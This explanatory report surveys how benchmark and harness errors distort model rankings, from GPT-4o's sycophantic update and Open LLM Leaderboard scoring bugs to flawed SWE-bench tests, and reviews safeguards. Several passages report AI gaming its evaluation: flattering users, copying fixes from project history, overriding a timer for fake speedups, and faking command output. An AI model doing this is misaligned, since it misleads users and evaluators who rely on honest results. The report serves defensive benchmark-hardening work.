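| A/B test with a small group of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

Some expert testers were concerned about the model's tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these vague concerns against the update's good results. It released the model on April 24 and 25 because users had responded positively, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

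The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on users' immediate reactions. A model that learned to earn approval by agreeing with people would tend to score well on both. Similarly, the HalfCheetah agents kept their high scores on fresh seeds because they were trained and tested in the same simulator.

A larger A/B test would only have measured more precisely which version users preferred at the time, not whether that version's advice was good for them. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

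By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode is good evidence that a release can pass every formal test and still be worse in a way that none of them measures. It is weaker evidence about the effect of choosing among many candidates. OpenAI did not publish the test results or the number of versions it compared, so it is unclear how much selection contributed. The new training reward could have made the model sycophantic even if OpenAI had built only one candidate.

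Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model before release.

A sycophancy test can catch a repeat of this failure, and expert testers may notice a problem that nobody has thought to measure. But OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, so it is hard to know how many good releases a company would block by acting on their unease.

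## Scoring and label errors that changed the order of models

Most language-model benchmarks use software to check each model's output against an answer key or a set of tests, rather than relying on users' opinions. Both the key and the software can contain mistakes. In several cases, researchers corrected a mistake and rescored the same models, which showed whether it had put the wrong model first.

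An error changes the order of two models only if it affects them differently. If model A is truly better than model B, B still gets the higher score when

B's error − A's error > A's true performance − B's true performance

Even an error of one point can change the winner if it affects only one of two models that are half a point apart.

### Three ways to score one exam

In 2023 Hugging Face, which hosts models and data sets, started the Open LLM Leaderboard to rank models that anyone can download. Readers noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on one of the leaderboard's tests, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, than it had in Meta's own paper. Analytics India Magazine reports that Yao Fu of the Allen Institute then tested LLaMA with plain prompts and found that it beat its rival Falcon on MMLU.

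Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the disagreement to the scoring code. Researchers were using three programs for the same exam:

- The original code, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compares how likely the model is to continue with A, B, C or D, and takes the likeliest letter as its answer.
- HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, lets the model write whatever it finds likeliest. If that is anything other than the correct letter, the answer is wrong.
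- The leaderboard's code, from the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each with its letter and full text.

The first two programs gave similar scores, but the third did not. This table shows three of the models, with MMLU accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Original code | Original score minus 14.8 | Leaderboard's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 48.8 | 48.8 |
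| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 43.6 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 41.0 | 52.7 |

In the middle column, every model's score is lower by 14.8 points, the drop for LLaMA-65B. This shared error leaves the order unchanged. The leaderboard's code lowered LLaMA-65B's score by the same 14.8 points but Falcon-40B's by only 3.1, which moved Falcon-40B from third place to first. All three programs used the same questions, so a lucky choice of questions cannot explain the change in order.

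Falcon also gained among the small models. LLaMA-7B beat Falcon-7B by 35.1% to 25.4% with the original code, but lost by 34.2% to 35.0% with the leaderboard's code. Hugging Face doesn't explain why the change helped Falcon. The programs also worded their prompts slightly differently, so the scoring method may not be the only cause.

The leaderboard's code was not obviously wrong. Three weak models scored 25% to 27% with the original code, about what random guessing would achieve, but 33% to 35% when the program compared complete answers. They may have known some of the material but been unable to match an answer to its letter. Hugging Face declined to name a best method. It pointed out that comparing only four letters helps a model that would otherwise have written something irrelevant, and may help it too much. EleutherAI's volunteers changed their code to match the original, and Hugging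 Face began scoring all the models again. This made its scores comparable with published ones, though not necessarily correct.

The problem returned when companies chose their own prompts for MMLU. In response, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) tested models with standardized prompts and published every prompt and prediction so that others could check the scoring.

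### Answers that ran on too long

Later in 2023 Hugging Face added DROP, a test in which models read a passage and count, sort or calculate something from it. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on all the other tests. Hugging Face's post about the investigation, *Open LLM Leaderboard*, describes two faults.

DROP's scoring code splits the model's answer and the correct answer into words and measures their overlap. It first rewrites numbers in a standard form, so that "10" becomes "10.0". But if a line break followed a number, the code did not parse it as a number and left it unchanged. A model that correctly answered "10" and then started a new line got no credit, because its "10" did not match the "10.0" in the correct answer.

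The second fault was that the harness ended each answer at the first full stop, which cut 12.25 down to 12. None of the models that Hugging Face examined in detail got any decimal answer right. The same rule let other answers run on. Stronger models tended to imitate the examples in the prompt, so they gave the answer, left a blank line and then generated a made-up next passage until they reached a full stop.

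The extra words were costly even when the number matched. DROP's F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's words that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct words that the model produced:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In Hugging Face's example, the correct answer is one number and the model's output contains seven different words after processing. The output scored zero, but repairing the number would have given a precision of 1/7 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 25%.

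The two faults affect the order differently. Losing every decimal answer affects all models about equally. If a tenth of the answers are decimals and each model is as good at those as at the rest, every score falls by a tenth, so a 5-point lead shrinks to 4.5 and the order stays the same. The penalty for generating more text after the answer depended on how each model tended to end its answers. Falcon-180B and Mistral-7B scored lower than their other results suggested, while Yi-34B and Tigerbot-70B did well.

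As a quick test, Hugging Face cut the saved answers at the first line break and rescored them. The new DROP scores correlated with the models' averages on four other tests, as the team had expected. This is good evidence that the repair removed a large fault, although a test of a different skill need not agree with the others. Cutting the answers could not restore the missing decimals. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples, so it removed DROP and never published a corrected ranking.

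Like DROP, the school mathematics test GSM8K had an unsuitable stopping rule. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that this rule had unfairly lowered the scores of wordy models.

### Correct mathematics in the wrong format

A larger repair followed in 2025. The leaderboard's second version included MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult mathematics problems. Each model received five worked examples and had to end its answer with the same fixed sentence. The harness searched for that sentence, extracted the answer, converted it to a mathematical expression and compared it with the correct one.

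Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures at every step of scoring. The harness missed answers that a model had put in a box, a common way to mark a result in mathematics. It failed to read many matrices, intervals and percentages. It also counted 0.333333 as different from 1/3, and "k = 1" as different from 1.

Hugging Face replaced this code with its own checker, Math-Verify, and rescored all 3,751 submitted models. Models gained an average of 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points, but the order changed because the gains varied greatly. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually boxed their answers.

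Those ratios show how much the old harness had missed. A model's score was roughly

true accuracy × share of its correct answers that the harness recognized

If Math-Verify recognizes nearly all correct answers, the old harness recognized fewer than half of the correct answers from Qwen models and just over a third of those from DeepSeek models. A model that solved 30% of the problems and always used the fixed sentence would have scored higher than one that solved 60% and used the sentence a third of the time.

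After the repair, Nvidia's AceMath models took the top places on MATH-Hard, followed almost entirely by models derived from Qwen. On the overall leaderboard, some models rose by 200 places or more, but the top four stayed the same. MATH-Hard was one of six tests, so if all six counted equally, a 30-point gain on it would raise a model's overall score by only 5 points.

The old score was informative for a developer who needs the fixed sentence to feed a model's answers into other software, but it was misleading as a measure of mathematical ability. The post doesn't report how often Math-Verify accepts wrong answers, so the new scores could contain a smaller error in the other direction.

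### Mistakes in the answer key

Even when the harness works perfectly, it can mark correct answers wrong if the answer key contains mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. They trained a model on each collection and flagged examples where it predicted a different label with high confidence. People then checked the flagged examples and found that about half of the labels were wrong. They estimated that at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs.

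"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" compared large and small networks on corrected labels. On ImageNet, the smaller ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once the share of originally mislabelled test images rose by 6%. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 overtook the larger VGG-19 after a rise of 5%. Correcting the labels in the ordinary ImageNet test set was therefore not enough to reverse the order. The finding matters more for data sets with more label errors than ImageNet.

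A likely reason is that the training data contains the same mistakes. If the people who labelled the photographs often confused two breeds of dog, a large network can learn to make the same mistake and be marked correct against the faulty test labels. A smaller network may learn only the broad pattern, give the right answer and be marked wrong. Random labelling mistakes would favour neither network, so they would act more like an error that affects both scores equally.

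How many mistakes it takes depends on two gaps. Suppose that the larger network leads by c points on correctly labelled examples and trails by d points on the mislabelled ones, after someone has corrected them. The smaller network is better overall if the mislabelled share is above

c / (c + d)

With c = 3 and d = 30, the limit is about 9%. The larger network would still score higher on a test with 6% of such examples, but the smaller one would score higher if the test had 12%.

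Later work found similar mistakes in language-model tests. For MMLU-Redux, a revision of MMLU, Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 questions by hand and estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain an error. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Hugging Face cited MMLU-Redux and another revision, MMLU-Pro, among its reasons for replacing the leaderboard's tests in 2024.

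Label errors matter more as models improve. If the answer key is wrong on 6.5% of a test's questions, a model that never gives the key's wrong answers can score at most about 93.5%. When the best models all score around 90%, the mislabelled questions can easily affect their scores by more than the gaps between them, and a model that has learned the key's errors gains an advantage.

### Patches that pass weak tests

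Coding benchmarks use a set of tests instead of an answer key. Each task in SWE-bench comes from a real problem report on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The agent reads the report and changes the code, and the harness then runs tests that the agent has not seen, including tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix.

Passing the tests does not prove that a patch is correct. In one task, a curve-fitting function must handle missing values in either of two lists. The original test has missing values in both. A patch from an IBM agent removed the missing values from each list separately and stopped with an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the test, but it fails when only one list has missing values.

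Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, looked for such patches on two versions of the benchmark, Lite with 300 tasks and Verified with 500. They had GPT-4o write additional tests, for about $1.60 per task, and ran them on the human fix and on every agent's accepted patch. When an agent's patch behaved differently from the human fix, two of the researchers inspected the code. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. On those tasks, 28.4% of accepted patches on Lite and 15.7% on Verified were wrong.

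They also repaired the program that reads the test results. It could misread the name of a test when the log entry ran over two lines, and it had recorded wrong test names for more than half of the tasks. Together, the two repairs exposed 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had accepted. These were the top two agents on each leaderboard in December 2024, among those with published patches:

| Leaderboard | Agent | Score before | Score after | Wrong patches |
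|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Amazon Q Developer Agent | 55.0% | 53.6% | 7 |
| Verified | devlo | 54.2% | 53.6% | 3 |
| Lite | Globant Code Fixer Agent | 48.3% | 46.3% | 6 |
| Lite | devlo | 47.3% | 46.0% | 4 |

Amazon's agent dropped from sole first place to a tie for first on Verified. Globant's agent stayed first on Lite, but its lead shrank from three tasks to one.

Eighteen of the 44 entries on Lite (40.9%) and 11 of the 45 on Verified (24.4%) changed rank, but no entry moved more than three places on Lite or two on Verified. Most of the moves were between agents with nearly equal scores. Almost every agent lost a point or two, so the agents shared much of the error.

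These orderings were already uncertain because the random error at a score of about 54% is about 2.2 points per agent, much more than Amazon's original lead of 0.8 points. But the loss of 1.4 points is large enough to affect claims of a new record, since the median rise in the top score on Verified in 2025 was 0.8 points, according to Xu and colleagues.

The additional tests can also miss wrong patches, so 345 is a minimum. Yu and colleagues could write tests only for tasks that at least one agent had apparently solved.

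### Tests that reject correct patches

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know why models still failed the remaining tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

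In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the problem report did not mention. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so an otherwise correct patch failed if it used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For one mathematical function, the original programmers had fixed three problems at once, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

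OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks are still 16.4% of all 500 tasks. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models would already be close to it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of the error rate, 5% to 10%.

An impossible test is a shared error because it affects every model that works only from the task description equally. It becomes a candidate-specific error if a model saw the original fix in training, because that model can supply the missing detail. OpenAI first noticed this when its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`. In its written reasoning, the model noted that the setting might have been added around version 4.1 of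 the software, a detail it could have learned from the release notes.

Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points on this benchmark. The record had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months. Some of the 31 may have been good guesses, but a gain of this size could easily decide which model comes first.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, in conversations of up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details for some tasks. The results don't show which model gained the most from this, because OpenAI did not estimate the effect on each model's score or publish a corrected ranking. The company stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

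### Solutions in the project history

An agent that has never seen a fix may still be able to look it up. Programmers use a tool called Git to record every change to a project, so a benchmark that supplies a project's complete history also supplies the later fix. SWE-bench's developers had tried to remove this later history, but some of it remained accessible until they corrected their code. Before running a model, Epoch AI now deletes everything recorded after the problem report and blocks network access.

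SWE-Bench Pro had the same weakness. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports an analysis by Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 passed by reading the answer in the history in more than 12% of the runs that Datacurve reviewed, while most models ignored the history. If those runs were typical, the fault could raise the two models' scores by up to about 12 points and most other models' scores by almost nothing. The real gain would be smaller, because the two models could have solved some of the tasks without seeing the answer.

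The order of models on SWE-Bench Pro also depends on the software around them. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares two sets of scores. CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, tested all the models with one uniform setup, while their developers had each used their own:

| Model | CAIS's setup | Developers' own figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 50.5% | 57.7% |

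Neither order is necessarily wrong. A uniform setup makes the comparison more direct, but it may suit one model better than another. The developers' figures measure how well each model works with software designed for it.

OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that reviews assisted by AI agents identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while human engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on July 8, 2026, less than five months after making it.

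Some broken tasks can still be passed. If all of the broken tasks, 30% of the total, were impossible, no model could score above 70%, yet the best score had reached 80.3%, so the best-scoring model must have passed at least a third of them. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, since the engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Copied or remembered solutions could explain others. An independent audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable, which is consistent with a score of 80.3%.

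### Benchmarks now in use

Epoch AI still publishes scores for SWE-bench Verified but labels the benchmark "Flawed". Hugging Face has archived the Open LLM Leaderboard. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings before OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had found models copying solutions from the project history.

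Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows how often the benchmarks behind such a ranking now change. The index began in May 2026 with three benchmarks. In June the company replaced its SWE-Bench Pro tasks with DeepSWE, and in October replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch. Agents may use the internet on FrontierCode, but an attempt scores zero if the agent looked up the original solution.

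In November Artificial Analysis adopted corrected tests for Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The old tests had rejected some valid solutions. They had also run the agent's code with too few restrictions, which could have let it interfere with its own score. Artificial Analysis applied the new tests to the saved output of each attempt, so the agents did not have to run again. An attempt kept its old score if its result changed only because the tests give slightly different results from run to run, so the changes in score reflect the corrections rather than chance.

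### Decisions based on a wrong ranking

None of these accounts identifies a company or researcher who chose a model because a faulty ranking put it first. Such choices seem likely, since people use leaderboards to find models, but the published evidence covers only the scores. The clearest documented mistake is OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for Verified.

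OpenAI also uses coding results to make release and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities. An error shared by all models can harm these decisions even if it leaves the models in the right order. Tests that reject correct work make all models look less capable than they are, so a company could underestimate the precautions a new model needs.

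## What the cases share, and which safeguards work

Statistical corrections exposed few of the errors in these cases. People usually found them by running the winner under different conditions, watching what it did, or noticing a score that could not be right. The table compares the main cases with the tuning of Glucose, a logic solver whose fastest settings gave wrong answers.

| Case | Candidates | Number | Error | Could the search exploit it? | Who noticed, and how |
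|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Solver settings | Not reported (12 searches) | Fast wrong answers | Yes | Researchers, who asked the solver's developers |
| HalfCheetah | Training and planner settings | 40 per search | Reward for cartwheels, overflow | Yes | Researchers, when runs crashed |
| Q*bert | Versions of a network | 798 per round | Bug in the game | Yes | Researchers, from the agent's play |
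| AutoML | Configurations | 500 per search in the main analysis | Luck | Yes | Researchers, from test data |
| Prompt loops | Instructions | Up to 80 per run | Luck | Yes | Researchers, from unused questions |
| GPU code | Programs | 40 per task | Reuse of old answers in memory | Yes | Outside users, who reran the programs |
| Research agents | Solutions | Not reported | Scoring code that always returned 0.0 | Yes | The system's developers, from a perfect score |
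| Llama 4 | Chat models | 27 private models | Voters' taste, different model released | Probably | Outsiders, from the released version |
| GPT-4o | Model updates | Not published | Users' approval of flattery | Yes, through a training reward | OpenAI, from early use |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Finished models | 3,751 on one test | Correct answers marked wrong | No evidence | Readers, from scores in Meta's paper |

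These cases are a selected sample too. A 150-fold speedup attracts attention, while a false gain of 3% usually does not. The published errors are therefore probably larger than typical ones, and we can't estimate from them how many small errors remain undetected.

### Where selection made a flaw worse

A false winning score doesn't prove that selection amplified a flaw. The flaw might have raised most candidates' scores equally, or the developer might have chosen the winner for another reason. Scoring the same candidates with and without the flaw as the search goes on gives better evidence.

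Glucose is a program that decides whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. In 2012 researchers tuned it for speed with SMAC, a search program based on Bayesian optimization, and soon found settings that seemed to set a new record on industrial problems. But the settings had triggered a bug that made Glucose report some solvable formulas as unsolvable. Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017) reconstructed the episode in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, using 12 searches that did not check the solver's answers. They then scored each search's best settings over time on separate test problems, in two ways. The first score measured only running time, without checking the answers. The second gave the worst possible score to any settings that produced even one wrong answer.

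The trusting score kept improving, but after 300 to 3,000 seconds of search the checked score began to get worse, and its median eventually reached the worst possible value. Both scores came from the same 12 searches, so differences between searches cannot explain the gap. The all-or-nothing penalty exaggerates the damage, because one wrong answer counts as much as a hundred. But a median at the worst value means that at least half of the searches had moved to faulty settings. Eggensperger and colleagues explain that on hard problems a bug that produces wrong answers often makes the solver faster, so a search for speed tends to find it.

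The evidence for random error is just as direct. In Saito and Nomura's simulations, the validation score rose while true performance fell. Schneider and colleagues tracked the test error of each new best configuration.

The evidence from the other bugs is less complete. Zhang and colleagues never ranked their candidates in a repaired simulator, and reruns of the winning GPU programs did not show whether the search had discarded better ones. With Llama 4 and GPT-4o, a flaw and a selection occurred together, but the companies published no scores that could show a link between them. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, nobody has documented a search that exploited the scoring errors.

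### Reusing test data safely

A fresh test, such as the 64-question audit for prompt loops, protects against lucky scores only until its result influences the next choice. Two methods from 2015 make it safer to reuse a test by limiting what each result reveals.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a reusable holdout. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the developer and the held-out data:

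1. The developer asks for an average between 0 and 1, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The algorithm computes it on the training data and on the held-out data.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training average. The developer learns only that the held-out data roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
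5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single held-out example can influence the answers, so the developer learns little that could help fit a model to those examples. Agreement does not use up the budget, so a small budget can cover a very large number of questions if most models do not overfit.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no model could truly be more than 50% accurate. The simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign and a magnitude of at least 0.01 in both sets, then predicted each label by a majority vote of 500 of them. The resulting model scored over 63% on the ordinary held-out set.

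Selection produces that figure. An attribute that passes the 0.01 cutoff by luck has an average held-out correlation of about 0.015. Adding up the votes from 500 such attributes shifts the total towards the right label by 0.015 × √500, or 0.34 standard deviations, and a normal variable with this shift has the right sign 63% of the time. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy, matching the threshold set in this experiment.

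To guarantee a 95% chance that every error is below 5 points, with 200 questions and a budget of ten, the formula in the proof requires roughly 60 million held-out examples. The experiment worked with only 10,000 because it used settings that the proof does not cover.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler method for machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a step of 1 point and a previous best of 80%, a submission that scores 80.6% is shown as 80%, while one that scores 81.4% is shown as 81%. Participants therefore can't learn from small, lucky changes. Bertran and colleagues' one-bit feedback for research agents adapts this idea.

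Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against an attack that requires no machine learning. The attacker submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the combined answer should score about 61% on an ordinary leaderboard, although it is no better than guessing on new cases. In their simulations with 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard's error grew rapidly with the number of submissions, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as the margin by which the best single random submission beat 50% by chance.

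The simulations used a version of the Ladder that sets its own step: a submission must beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. If the two submissions differ in correctness on 10% of 4,000 labels, the step is about 0.5 percentage points. Blum and Hardt also applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality competition, and the rankings hardly changed. This shows that the Ladder did little harm there, but because the competition had shown little overfitting, it doesn't show that the Ladder prevented any.

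The fixed-step version's worst-case guarantee is weak. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 labels, even the best step size ensures only that the error stays below about 22 points. A participant can also learn more by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest using one Ladder for each rank instead of one for each participant, which removes the assumption that each participant has only one account.

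### Fresh data, same bug

Neither method helps if the harness scores the held-out cases wrongly. When the image classifier gains 3 points by crashing, its training and held-out scores agree, so Thresholdout returns the false score and deducts nothing from the budget. The Ladder reports a 3-point improvement, and a model that runs without crashing then has to beat the false score.

The Glucose searches show the same thing in practice. The researchers tested on problems separate from those used for tuning, but as long as they trusted the solver's answers, the faulty settings still looked better, and only a change in the scoring exposed the bug.

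### Safeguards against evaluation bugs

For Glucose, the remedy is a separate program that checks each answer. If the solver reports that a formula has a solution, the checker can substitute the solver's values into the formula. Some solvers also supply a proof when they report that no solution exists, and a checker can verify it. Eggensperger and colleagues recommend checking during the search because a solver can have far too many configurations to test in advance; Riss, for example, has 214 parameters and about 10^86 configurations. They also suggest first running a search solely to find bugs.

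Many tasks have no such exact check, but a second, independently written harness can also help reveal errors. Differences between three versions of one training algorithm revealed an inconsistent time limit in Atari, and differences between three scoring programs explained the dispute over MMLU. Different results don't show which program is right, and two programs that share code may produce the same wrong score.

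A second harness should score all the finalists, because small differences in how each one is run can affect the results. Eggensperger and colleagues gave two tuning programs the same problem, with the full file path for one and a shorter path for the other. The path's length affected how the solver used memory and changed its running time by up to 20%.

Checking scores against a known limit, such as the hardware limit for GPU programs, takes less work. Toromanoff and colleagues used similar reasoning to reject the Atlantis score. Even a lower limit of zero on running time is useful, because some solvers have reported negative times, which a search for speed would rank ahead of any valid time.

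The harness should normally give crashes, overflows and time-outs the worst score. Eggensperger and colleagues warn that if the harness doesn't detect crashes, a search for short running times will find settings that crash quickly. Some games are an exception, because a good player may survive until time runs out. Toromanoff and colleagues' rule of ending a game after 5 minutes without reward suits these games better.

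The code that enforces these rules can have bugs too. In a published comparison of SMAC with a rival tuning program, the code that ran the solver for SMAC failed to stop the solver at the time limit. Old runs continued in the background, sometimes for days, and slowed the computer. A typo also made the code count every correct "unsolvable" answer as a time-out, which affected about half of the problems. The rival program didn't use this code, so the comparison was unfair to SMAC.

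Inspecting the top-scoring candidates by hand can reveal faults that nobody predicted. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* starts with the fastest programs. This approach finds false high scores but misses good candidates that the harness scored too low, so developers should also inspect some candidates with surprisingly low scores.

Isolation prevents a candidate from changing its own score. KernelBench, for example, measured time with an ordinary Python function that a submitted program could replace. If the replacement always returned zero, the harness reported an infinite speedup. Running the timer in a separate process blocks this. Hiding the labels as well leaves agents with less labelled data to train on, a fifth less in Hambardzumyan and colleagues' AIRA2. Isolation also doesn't correct errors in the evaluation itself, such as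 a faulty simulator.

### Searching for exploits before the agents do

Developers usually repair a harness after someone reports an exploit. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had language models look for exploits first. They took 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work by typing commands, and told three leading models to pass the tests without doing the work. The models could not see the test code, but they succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). One task was to set up a virtual screen with three resolutions. Some agents instead replaced the program that lists the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. Because the models were told to cheat, the 16% does not measure how often agents cheat without such instructions.

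The repair method has three roles:

1. A hacker tries to pass the tests without solving the task. It gets up to three attempts per round and can read the test code.
2. A fixer changes the tests to block the exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the system discards the change and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The loop repeats until the hacker fails or reaches the limit of ten rounds. Fixers also share repairs between tasks that use the same test code. Zhong and colleagues used a relatively weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, to repair the tests, then attacked them with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro:

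| Attempts that passed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, attacks without hints | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest attempts | 76.1% | 65.2% |

The zeros for KernelBench don't show that every attack failed. An attack counted as successful only if the harness reported a speedup of at least 12 times, so a program with a false threefold speedup could still pass. The researchers also tested only one task, although all 100 tasks in that part of the benchmark share the same checks.

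On KernelBench, the loop also produced final tests that rejected every honest program. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with one fixed solution, which didn't use PyTorch's standard function for loading new GPU code. The fixer blocked that function along with the exploits. After the researchers showed the fixer the failures, it relaxed the checks. The tests then accepted 98% of Gemini's honest programs, as they had before the repairs, and still blocked all the attacks.

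On Terminal Bench, the repaired tests rejected about one in seven honest attempts that the original tests would have accepted. In one task, a new check compared the agent's calculation with a reference and rejected solutions that changed the formula in a reasonable way. Some of the rejected attempts may have been wrong, but an outer loop that used these tests would probably lose some good candidates. Other faults cannot be repaired in the test code. One task requires the agent to overwrite a file before deleting it, but inside the test container this looks the same as ordinary deletion.

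### Is it fair to repair the harness after seeing the winner?

A developer who looks for bugs only when an unwelcome candidate wins will remove the errors that help that candidate and leave those that help others. The choice of repair can also be biased. Suppose a fault has two reasonable repairs, and each changes a favoured candidate's lead by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. Picking the more favourable repair adds an average of 0.56 points to the lead. A developer could easily have made such a biased choice with MMLU, where one defensible scoring method put Falcon first and another put LLaMA first.

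Leaving a known bug in place isn't neutral either, because the search has already favored candidates that benefit from it. A wrong answer from Glucose is wrong no matter who noticed it or why. The developer can avoid most of the bias by deciding what counts as correct before seeing the new ranking and by applying the repair to every candidate. SIREN, Zhang and colleagues' method for reporting prompt searches, imposes a similar order of steps.

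A fair repair could follow these steps:

1. Stop the search and save every candidate, output and score, including those of rejected candidates.
2. Write down the fault and the new scoring rule. Ask someone who does not know the ranking to review them.
3. Test the repaired harness on known exploits, which it should reject, and on different kinds of honest solution, which it should accept.
4. Score all the candidates again.
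5. Inspect the new leaders and some candidates whose scores changed sharply. A bug-aware estimate can help decide which to inspect first.
6. If this reveals another fault, return to step 2. Otherwise choose the winner and score it once on unused data.
7. Publish the old and new rankings together with the reason for the repair.

### What it costs to re-score 200 candidates

The computing time needed depends mainly on what the developer saved. Suppose training one candidate takes 10 GPU-hours, testing it takes half a GPU-hour, and checking its saved answers takes one minute on an ordinary processor. Training and testing the original 200 candidates would then have taken 2,100 GPU-hours.

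| What the developer saved | Work after the repair | Cost for 200 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | Check the answers again | 3.3 hours, no GPU |
| All models, but not their outputs | Run the tests again | 100 GPU-hours |
| Only the settings | Train and test again | 2,100 GPU-hours |

With all 200 models saved, the developer could re-score them and run ten finalists through a second harness in 105 GPU-hours, 5% of the compute used for the search. Inspecting the finalists would take someone another ten hours, at an hour each. A developer who had deleted all the losing models would have to rerun the whole search.

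If the fault can only raise scores, the developer may not need to re-score every candidate after the repair. Suppose the top four old scores are 98, 97, 91 and 90, and the first three become 70, 72 and 91. No remaining candidate can score above 90, so the developer can stop after three. This shortcut also requires the harness to give the same result each time. It could have missed the best model on MATH-Hard, where the repair raised scores.

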